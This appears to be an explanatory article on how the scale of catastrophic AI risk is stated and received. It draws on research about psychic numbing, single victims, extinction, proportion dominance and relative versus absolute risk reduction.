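# Communicating Catastrophic AI Risk: Which Ways of Stating Its Scale Hold Public and Policy Attention

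## The parts of a statement about catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause, or help people cause, death or harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Most warnings concern future systems. Developers may fail to ensure that AI far more capable than today's acts as people intend, which specialists call the alignment problem, or people may use capable AI to build weapons of mass destruction. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no death toll to cite. Anyone who warns of one must choose how to describe its size, and that choice may affect whether an audience worries, trusts the speaker or acts.

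Before 2023, these warnings circulated mostly in specialist writing. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, rate it as apparently the most successful such effort at winning public and media attention. By September 2026, one post on X was enough to make the news. In *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, McGreevy (2026) reported for Fox Business on an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic.

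### The five parts

A statement about the size of the risk can have up to five parts, though hardly anyone includes all five. Severity is how bad the event would be, whether in deaths, in money or simply "everyone". Probability is how likely the event is, and the time span is the period that probability covers. A comparison sets the risk beside another danger. The speaker may also say what can be done about the risk.

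Severity and probability come from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew many of their examples from nuclear safety, and they held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Short warnings about AI tend to leave out the scenario. "Extinction" is an outcome, and a listener who wants to know how it would come about has to look elsewhere.

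The time span affects how large a risk a given probability describes. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers generally express probability per unit of time, such as per year. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant, a total probability P over n years corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Ten per cent within a decade is then about 1.05% a year, and ten per cent within a century is about 0.105%. Someone who hears only "10%" cannot tell which the speaker means, although the yearly risks differ by a factor of about ten.

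Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk in a rough symbolic equation, as hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the crossing is very risky in a rowboat and fairly safe in a liner. More safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero. A warning that describes only the hazard leaves out what can be done to reduce the risk.

### Five statements taken apart

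Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit; "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The 5% figure is the median answer from a survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hubinger estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Some statutes count an event as catastrophic once deaths or damage in dollars pass a set level.

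| Statement | Severity | Probability | Time span | Comparison | What can be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | None | None | Pandemics, nuclear war | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Everyone dies | Certainty, if anyone builds it | None | None | Implied: do not build it |
| Median of surveyed researchers | Outcomes such as extinction | 5%, if AI reaches human level | None | None | None |
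| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans die | More than 10% | Next decade | None | None |
| Legal threshold | Deaths or dollars above a set level | None | None | None | Whatever duties the law attaches |

The 2023 statement contains no number, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it. The signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war only as a priority. They did not claim that AI is as likely to kill people as a pandemic, or as deadly as a nuclear war.

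The book's title is a conditional. It states what would follow from building superintelligence, but not whether or when anyone will build it. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* quotes Soares as putting that at "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", but readers can't infer this estimate from the title alone. The 5% is also conditional, on AI reaching human-level intelligence, and because it is a median, it doesn't show how widely the researchers' answers differed.

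Hubinger's estimate is the only one of the five that includes a severity, a probability and a time span. But "more than 10%" is a minimum, so someone who believes 11% could say it, and so could someone who believes 80%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he described the figure as his personal view and later said that the risk from the models available today remains low. Details like these are easily lost when the estimate is repeated. The headline on McGreevy's article kept the decade, but the page's browser title omits the time span and describes a "senior Anthropic official" who "admits" a risk above 10 percent.

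A legal threshold differs from the other four because it defines how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic, without predicting anything. That threshold may be far below extinction, so a legislator and a campaigner can both say "catastrophic" and mean events of very different size.

### Expected loss

The usual way to boil severity and probability down to one figure is to multiply them. For a single possible event,

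expected loss = probability × severity.

If severity is a number of deaths, the result is the statistically expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this use of the word "risk" to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power stations, and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. But specialists also use "risk" for the probability alone, and the entry cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had almost no effect on ordinary speech. An expert who calls a risk "enormous" because the expected number of deaths is large, even though the probability is small, may well leave the audience thinking that the event is likely.

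A one in 10,000 chance of an event that kills all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of 800,000 deaths, the same as an event that is certain to kill 800,000 people. Almost nobody would hear the two statements as equivalent, because the first describes something that very probably won't happen but would leave no survivors if it did.

Some of that difference is reasonable. Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" was a misleading definition of risk because it equates an unlikely large disaster with a likely small one. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses smaller numbers, comparing a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected losses are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so someone who only wanted to minimize expected deaths would choose the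 second gamble. Someone who wanted above all to avoid large disasters would choose the first, and the entry treats this as a morally reasonable form of caution. In the case of extinction, a count of the dead also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

The rest of the difference is psychological. A listener may round a small probability down to zero, or focus on the word "extinction" and ignore the odds. The product of probability and severity is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict how a listener will react.

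Kaplan and Garrick proposed replacing the single number with a curve that gives, for every level of damage x, the probability of damage at least that great. They added that one curve is not enough, since the analyst is uncertain about the curve itself. A person might put the chance of an AI-related event that kills at least a hundred people at 60%, of one that kills at least a million at 10%, and of extinction at 1%. These estimates are consistent because they are three points on the same curve. A legal threshold belongs near the left end of the curve, and Hubinger's estimate at the far right. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two ends may come from people talking about different values of x.

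### Kinds of framing

Framing is the choice of wording or emphasis, which can change how an audience judges a matter. Three kinds are relevant to scale. Absolute framing gives a count, such as 800 million deaths. Relative framing gives a share of a group, such as a tenth of humanity, or a proportional change, such as a doubling of the risk. Comparative framing sets the risk beside another danger, as in "a disaster on the scale of nuclear war."

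A proportional change is the easiest of these to misread, because it means little without a starting point. A risk doubles if it goes from one in a million to two in a million, but also if it goes from 10% to 20%.

Researchers draw a second distinction, independent of the first, between equivalence frames and emphasis frames. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) defines equivalence frames as presenting the same aspect of an issue in logically equivalent ways, such as "two-thirds of voters support the policy" and "one-third oppose it." Changes of scale also count, such as giving a rate per 100 people or per 10,000, or an amount per day or per year. Emphasis frames pick out different aspects of an issue, such as the moral consequences of homelessness or its economic cost.

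In a world of eight billion people, "800 million deaths" and "a tenth of humanity" are an equivalence pair, as are "5%" and "one in twenty". Comparing the risk to nuclear war adds a new fact, so comparative framing is a kind of emphasis framing. "Extinction" and "eight billion deaths" are not quite equivalent, because extinction also means that future people would never be born.

Brugman cites work by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, who argued in 2006 that logically equivalent wordings can still carry different information, because a speaker's choice of wording is a clue to the speaker's own view. An official who says "a 95% chance that we survive" probably wants to reassure people, and a listener who infers this isn't making a mistake.

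The two kinds of experiment answer different questions. A 2018 review of framing experiments in political communication, by Brugman and a colleague, found that roughly nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. Studies of AI messages also mostly use emphasis frames. Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI as an existential threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages on six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. In both studies the messages differed in subject, and therefore also in how near, familiar or believable the danger seemed. Such results can show that one topic moves people more than another, but not whether "5%" works better than "one in twenty", or a death toll better than a share of humanity. The best evidence on those questions comes from research on disasters, health and climate.

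Emphasis experiments have the advantage of realism, because politicians and journalists choose which side of an issue to talk about all the time but rarely choose between two arithmetically equivalent sentences.

### What a message can change

A warning about catastrophic AI risk can "work" in several ways. It can change a belief, such as how likely people think extinction is. It can change how worried people feel, even if their beliefs stay the same. It can raise salience, meaning how high people rank the issue among the problems they consider important. It can also win support for a policy or lead someone to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. Any of these changes may last for years or disappear by the next morning, and a questionnaire completed straight after reading cannot measure how long they last.

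Researchers find it hard to separate likelihood from impact. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across three studies. In the first, they asked people how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They came to suspect that the answers mixed up likelihood with impact, so from the second study on they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. They also sensibly recorded support for a petition separately from signing it, since people can express support without taking any action. Trippenbach and colleagues asked respondents to pick the messages that would make them most likely to act. These answers are respondents' predictions about themselves and may be a poor guide to what they do.

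Of these outcomes, commentators on AI polls most easily confuse worry and salience. Maria, a hypothetical respondent, rates her concern that people will lose control of AI at 80 out of 100, and the pollster records her as "very concerned". Later that week, another pollster asks her to rank six problems. She puts AI last, because her worry is 95 for grocery prices, 93 for healthcare, 90 for war, 88 for crime and 86 for housing.

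Maria's answers are consistent, because a person can be very worried about six things at once. The first pollster asked how worried she was, and the second asked her to rank her worries. Suppose she reads an alarming article and her worry about AI rises to 85. An experimenter would count that as a success, but AI is still sixth on her list. AI's salience also depends on how much she worries about other issues. If rents then fall and her worry about housing drops to 70, AI moves up to fifth, even though nobody has told her anything new about AI.

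Real polls also show that many people are concerned about AI but rank it below other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, but respondents in their own five-country survey ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 64% of Americans held that opinion. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found the same month that American voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. A campaigner who quotes the 64% as proof that people will vote on AI is mistaking an opinion about AI alone for a ranking of AI against other issues.

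## Death tolls, single victims and extinction

Most people's feelings don't grow in proportion to a death toll, so a warning about eight billion deaths may not overwhelm someone who finds the death of one child terrible. Psychologists use the term psychic numbing for the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows. Robert J. Lifton coined the term in 1967 for something more useful, the shutting off of feeling that let rescue workers carry on after the bombing of Hiroshima.

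Almost all the experiments on numbing concern famine, illness, floods or poverty, so applying them to warnings about AI is partly guesswork. They also measure people's reactions to a number at one moment. Feelings may also fade during a long crisis, but that is a separate problem.

### Three curves of concern

The psychologist Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, asked why people who would go to great trouble to rescue one stranger do so little about genocide. He thought that people act mostly on feeling, that feeling needs attention and a mental image, and that a large number does little to hold attention or create an image.

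He began by arguing that if every life has equal value, concern should grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so that saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. There is also a case for concern growing faster than that, because a very large loss can threaten the survival of a whole society. He argued that people's actual feelings follow neither pattern.

In one of his models, concern keeps rising with the number of lives but rises ever more slowly. The idea comes from research on the senses. S. S. Stevens found that perceived intensity ψ tends to follow a power of the physical intensity Φ,

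ψ = Φ^β,

with β usually below one. If β is 0.5, a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright. Applied to lives, this means that the first life saved matters a great deal, while hardly anyone feels a difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. Psychologists call this pattern psychophysical numbing.

Slovic thought this curve could not explain apathy about genocide, because it implies that a large massacre would still cause more concern than a small one. In his other model, the collapse of compassion, feeling is strongest for a single person, starts to fall at two and disappears at some larger number. He relied partly on experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who asked people to contribute to a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). Some participants read that it would save one sick child and others that it would save eight, and contributions were far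 larger for the single child. But when Kogut and Ritov let people choose between one child and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. People can apparently take numbers into account when they see both options together, but someone reading a single headline sees only one.

Other researchers have combined the two models into an inverted U, in which concern rises over the first few lives and then falls. The choice of curve would matter to a campaigner, because a bigger death toll adds little but never does harm if concern rises ever more slowly, whereas it weakens the message if compassion collapses.

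### Lives at risk in a brain scanner

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, compared these curves with the brain activity of 25 people, nearly all British, whom they scanned in 2019. Each participant read 200 short headlines based on real events, which gave a country, a cause and the number of people at risk, from one to tens of thousands. After two seconds, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared underneath. For comparison, participants faced the loss of lottery credits in another 100 trials.

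When credits were at stake, activity in some brain areas rose with the amount. The response to lives at risk in the UK seemed to collapse as the number grew. No area became more active, and many became less active, including one that researchers associate with taking other people's perspective. For lives abroad, most of the responsive areas showed an inverted U, responding weakly to one person, more strongly to two to 500 people, and weakly again above 500. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler formally tested for this shape only after seeing it in their graphs, so it needs confirming in new data.

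Weaker brain activity doesn't necessarily mean weaker concern, and two results don't fit a simple account in which large numbers leave people unmoved. In the three brain areas that the researchers had chosen in advance, the gap between responses to death and to survival grew with the number of victims once participants learned the outcome. When participants rated the headlines after the scan, they also tended to report more negative feelings when more people were affected.

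The same participants also imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 flood projects, half in the UK and half abroad. Each project would save a stated number of people. The table shows their average offers for four of the UK projects, with totals and limits calculated from the number of lives.

| Lives saved | Offer per life | Total offer | Most the budget allowed per life |
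|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 | £100,000 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 | £20,000 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 | £3,125 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 | about £9 |

The £7.04 is less surprising given that the budget limited offers to about £9 per person for a group that large. The cap doesn't explain the decline in the amount per person at small numbers, because only two or three of the 25 participants offered the full £100,000 for one, five or 32 lives. Even so, participants offered barely more in total for five people than for one.

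Still, total spending rose by about £13,800 on average with each tenfold increase in the number of lives, which fits concern that grows ever more slowly, not concern that collapses. Some participants may also have been estimating the cost of a flood project, which doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people it protects. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler say they cannot yet fully explain why spending rose while brain responses fell, and they advise caution about the spending results until someone replicates them with a larger sample.

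### From a million deaths to eight billion

Suppose that concern follows the logarithm of the number of deaths, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from one death to a million takes six tenfold steps. Going from a million to eight billion takes

log₁₀(8,000,000,000 / 1,000,000) = log₁₀ 8,000 ≈ 3.9

steps, slightly fewer than going from one death to 10,000. A campaigner who replaces "a million people could die" with "everyone could die" adds more than 7.9 billion deaths to the message, but on this assumption gains less concern than someone who goes from one death to 10,000.

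This is far beyond the range anyone has tested. The headlines in the scanner study involved up to about 50,000 lives, and eight billion is 160,000 times that. The result also depends heavily on the formula. If concern followed the square root of the number of deaths, as in the brightness example, eight billion deaths would cause about 89 times as much concern as a million.

Another reason to be wary of the extrapolation is that the victims in these experiments are strangers, whereas "everyone" includes the reader and the reader's children. When Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler asked participants why events at home might affect them more than events abroad, participants cited the chance that such events would reach them or people they knew more than they cited identification with the victims. Extinction may therefore frighten people for reasons that have little to do with compassion, and we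 can't learn much about that kind of fear from research on numbing.

### One victim or many

If large numbers fail to move people, an obvious remedy is to describe a single victim. Charities have long done this, and the best-known evidence for it comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People who had just taken part in a study could donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced starvation, and others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. Those who read about Rokia gave far more. When people read both her story and the statistics, the average gift was only $1.43, which did not differ reliably from the $1.14 given by those who read only the statistics.

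One experiment has tried the same approach with AI. Tabi Ward led it as an honours thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the results. The team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scope of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

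Concern rose after both kinds of story, but only slightly more after the stories about individuals (coefficient = 0.06, p = .016). In a sample of this size, that p-value implies that the type of victim explained roughly 0.3% of the variance in people's concern.

Ward's team attributed the difference to vividness. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 difference, while a sense that the risk was controllable accounted for almost none of it. (One chart caption in the post lists the individual stories as less vivid, but the coefficients agree with the main text.) The team did not vary vividness on its own, so a story may have seemed more vivid because it had worried people more.

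The story that participants found most compelling was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story that the team had not based on a news report, so an invented victim can apparently hold people's attention. But no version of any story described the death of all humanity, so the experiment can't show whether one imagined victim holds attention better than "everyone dies".

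Other researchers have looked for the individual-victim effect and failed to find it. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that Rokia's appeal differed from the statistical one in several ways. It had a photograph, told a story, explained what the money would do and was only about a child. The statistics were a bulleted list without a picture and covered adults as well. Any of these differences could have produced the larger gifts.

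Hart and colleagues ran two experiments of their own. In one, 924 Americans read an appeal about a single mother in poverty, five mothers, millions of them, or one mother together with the statistics. In the other, 1,085 Americans read nearly identical appeals about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. The number of victims made no significant difference to feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid in either experiment. Hart and colleagues don't call this a direct replication. Their participants pledged money they might win in a draw, whereas Small and colleagues asked for money people had already earned.

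In 2024, Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia study itself. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. They estimated that the type of victim explained 0% of the variance, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.3%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ward's experiment on AI found an effect of about 0.3%, at the upper end of that interval. Hart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of .05, or 0.25% of the variance, and they acknowledge that their own studies were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. A very small or zero effect would explain all of these results. A writer may still have good reasons to tell one person's story, but it probably won't make readers much more concerned.

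A single victim's story may also be a poor way to change policy. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research by Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare programmes more after reading about poverty as a national problem than after reading about one poor person. In an earlier study, Hart found more support for climate policy when a news story described many threatened polar bears instead of one. The two experiments from 2018 didn't reproduce this pattern either, so the question isn't settled, but there is enough evidence to avoid assuming that a message that raises donations will also win votes for a law.

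A message can increase sympathy without increasing support for action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter written as if from the future, in some cases by their own child. The letters increased parents' sympathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

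### Whether extinction counts as a separate loss

Many people who work on existential risk want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of future generations, whom a death toll leaves out. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied whether the public agrees.

They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then judged which difference was greater in terms of badness, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead.

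In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 20% adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore find the first loss worse, but someone who cares most about humanity's future should find the second worse, because survivors of an 80% catastrophe could rebuild.

Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US and 196 Oxford students. Some of them received altered versions of the question. The researchers also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who judged the step from 80% to 100% the greater loss.

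| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A long and extremely good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

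Without a prompt, most people judged the first 80% to be the greater loss. A person who felt every death equally would give the same answer, so this isn't evidence of numbing. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate suffering and overlook the long-term consequences. More people picked the last 20% in the zebra and sterilization versions, which make the immediate harm less gripping, and this supports their explanation. In the American sample, however, the effect of sterilization fell just short of statistical significance.

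The reminder is closest to something a campaigner could write. Participants read that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died. This roughly doubled the share who saw the last 20% as the greater loss. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed, even though they had just read an explicit instruction to think about the long term.

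The promise of a wonderful future worked much better, but it also changed the scenario: participants had to accept a world without war, crime or depression, in which people are far happier than today. When Schubert and colleagues asked another group of Americans what they expected the future to be like if humanity survives, their average answer was that it would be only slightly better than the present. A campaigner using this argument would first have to persuade people that the future will be good, which is difficult to do while warning them about extinction.

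Advocates and everyone else differ widely, at 86% against 23% or 19%, though the 86% comes from only 28 people. An advocate who says "extinction" is probably thinking of the lost future, while most of the audience is thinking of the people who would die. Both sides may miss this difference because everyone agrees that the outcome would be terrible.

People can agree that extinction would be bad without ranking its prevention above other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The same split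 between worry and salience appears in polls about AI.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's top priority. Some first answered the same question about a threat to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others, so here people did respond to the difference between a million people and eight billion.

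That change is real but small compared with the difference in scale. Humanity is 8,000 times as large as the city, so even someone who required a 100% probability before putting the city first should require only 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%, for humanity if they weighed every life equally. The comparison with the city also had no detectable effect on how participants wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare or education.

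In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probability by severity, hoping they would then give more weight to extinction. The training did not change participants' priorities, but it lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction this century. The median estimate was 5% among people who had taken the training and 12% among those who had not.

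## Shares of a population and changes in risk

Readers often give more weight to a share, such as "a tenth of humanity", than to the equivalent count. Psychologists use the term proportion dominance for the tendency to value saving a larger share of a group over saving more lives. This tendency may make warnings of extinction more persuasive, because "everyone" is the largest possible share. It may also weaken the case for a proposed law, since a single law would probably remove only a small share of the danger.

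### The same lives in a smaller group

During the Rwandan refugee crisis of 1994, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996). Two of the programmes they could fund would bring clean water to refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a road programme and a jobs programme, but not with the other water programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. On average, they leaned slightly towards helping the small camp (0.45) and slightly away from helping the large one (−0.20). When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and the rest had no preference.

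The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive whatever the camp's size. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who mistakenly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

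Sensible worries that a little clean water might start a riot among 250,000 desperate people, or that survivors might catch cholera again, do not seem to explain the preference for the small camp. Only one of the 54 students in the first experiment mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, several of them as a reason to help the large camp. In the second experiment, these worries should have counted most against a large camp with almost no clean water, but students marked down a large camp just as much when it already had 93% of the water it needed.

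Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, suspected that people might do so much for a single victim because of the share of the group they can save. A girl trapped in a well is one victim out of one, so rescuing her saves 100% of the group. They tested this explanation against three others, which were that people respond to vivid details, to the certainty of a death, or to whether the accident has already happened. Only the share seemed to matter in both studies.

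In an often-cited comparison from one of those studies, Jenni and Loewenstein asked travellers at Pittsburgh airport how much priority they would give to a project that would prevent two pedestrian deaths a year at one junction. Some read that these were two of the four deaths in accidents at the junction, others that they were two of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania, and others two of 1,700 in the whole state. After adjustment for how each person used the rating scale, the average ratings were 0.66, 0.19 and −0.25. The order was as predicted, but each group had only 35 to 40 people, and the difference among the three fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < .06).

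Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found that people would pay less for government medical insurance when a disease had more incurable victims, even though doctors could cure the same number of people. Baron suggested that people confuse proportions with differences, though the incurable victims may simply have discouraged them. In his second experiment, participants would pay the same for a reduction in risk whether he described it as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew that some of the risks were more common than others. Someone who distinguished percentages from numbers of lives would have noticed that reducing a common risk by a tenth saves many more lives than reducing a rare one by a tenth.

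### Judging one option or two

A count is hard to judge on its own. Few people know whether 4,500 lives is a good result for a water programme. A share is easier to judge because it falls on a scale from none to all. Researchers use the term "evaluability" for how easily people can judge a piece of information without something to compare it with.

Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, illustrates the idea with an ice cream experiment by Hsee and Leclerc. People who saw only one serving would pay more for seven ounces in an overfilled cup than for eight ounces in an underfilled one, but people who saw both would pay more for the eight ounces. Psychologists call judging an option on its own separate evaluation, and judging options side by side joint evaluation. A voter reading one headline is usually making a separate evaluation, while a legislator dividing a budget is more often making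 a joint one.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to play the head of a medical charity. The students first considered one disease at a time and said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% required a treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. The median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The students then ranked three treatments side by side. The treatment for the rarest disease would save 10,000 people, or 67% of its victims, and the one for the most common would save 20,000, or 7%. In this comparison, 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved and only 16% by the share of victims saved.

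Side-by-side comparison was much less effective at weakening the preference for larger shares in Bartels's study. His 44 students considered problems such as an anthrax attack, in which an antibiotic could save 225 of 300 people in one city or 230 of 920 in another. When they saw both options, 48% of their answers still leaned towards the larger share, although choosing it meant five more deaths. Jenni and Loewenstein found no weakening in their other study, where 51% of participants put saving 25 of 25 people above saving 25 of 50,000, whether they rated the two programmes separately or compared them directly.

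The studies may disagree mostly because choosing the larger share meant giving up different numbers of lives. It meant giving up none in Jenni and Loewenstein's problem, five in Bartels' problem, and up to 10,000 in the ranking by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* (Mata, 2016) offers some support for this explanation. Mata gave 100 students problems such as choosing between a small burning house, where they could save all 10 people inside, and a big one with 100 people inside. When they could save 10 people from either house, students chose the larger share in 62% of problems. When they could save 11 from the big house, the figure fell to 35%, so a single extra life changed many answers but not all of them.

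### What deliberation does

Many people seem to reject the preference for larger shares when they think about it. After another 70 students had made their choices, Bartels asked them how much weight the number of lives and the share should have, and 49 rated the number as more important. Students who had favoured larger shares also tended to say that the number should have influenced them more than it did, or the share less.

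Bartels then selected 54 students who scored at either extreme on a questionnaire about thinking styles. On a scale from 0 (always favours the number) to 1 (always favours the share), those who preferred analysis averaged 0.34 and those who relied on intuition averaged 0.52. Mata found a similar pattern among about 100 Americans online. Those who favoured the share at the expense of the number answered faster and did slightly worse on tests of reasoning and numeracy, with correlations between −.20 and −.31. Participants made this choice in 52% of problems, but only one of the five problems of this kind was about human lives; the others were about songbirds, jobs, otters and fish.

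These are correlations, and neither researcher made anyone think harder, so people who enjoy analysis may differ from the rest in some other way. Earlier studies also disagree with each other. One linked the preference for shares to better numerical skills, while others found no link with numeracy or with scores on a university entrance test. Mata thinks the studies conflict because in some of them choosing the larger share did not mean saving fewer lives. That can't be the whole explanation, because it did mean saving fewer lives in one of the studies that found no link with numeracy, according to Mata's classification.

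Campaigners therefore can't count on a short explanation to make people think in numbers, especially since the training Coleman and colleagues gave didn't change people's priorities.

### Relative and absolute reductions in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a closely related choice for decades, because they have to describe what a drug does. If p₀ is a patient's risk without the drug and p₁ the risk with it, then

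absolute risk reduction = p₀ − p₁

relative risk reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁).

If a drug lowers the risk of death from 2% to 1%, the absolute reduction is one percentage point, the relative reduction is 50%, and doctors must treat 100 patients to prevent one death. All three figures describe the same effect, but according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk Reduction in systematic reviews*, clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when they read the relative reduction. Patients respond the same way to cholesterol-lowering drugs.

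The way a reduction in risk is stated can greatly affect people's decisions. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes research on patients with high blood pressure, who would rarely have refused treatment when they read the relative reduction. The share who would have refused rose to 23% with the absolute reduction, 32% with the number needed to treat and 56% with the patient's own probability of benefiting. The review notes that relative figures also sway professionals, so there is little reason to assume that a minister's advisers would be unaffected.

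Relative figures persuade partly because they are usually larger. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, warns that relative figures tend to magnify perceived risk and reduce understanding. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* lists giving relative figures without absolute ones as a form of non-honesty. Its example is the claim that breast screening "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%", which amounts to one fewer death among 1,000 women.

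People who write clinical guidelines can use both relative and absolute effects. Relative effects are more consistent on average, so a doctor can apply them to patients who start with different risks. But anyone weighing a benefit against side effects needs to know its absolute size. Readers may judge an effect best when they see the risk with treatment and the risk without it. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review in which people judged an effect more accurately from those two percentages than from the relative reduction.

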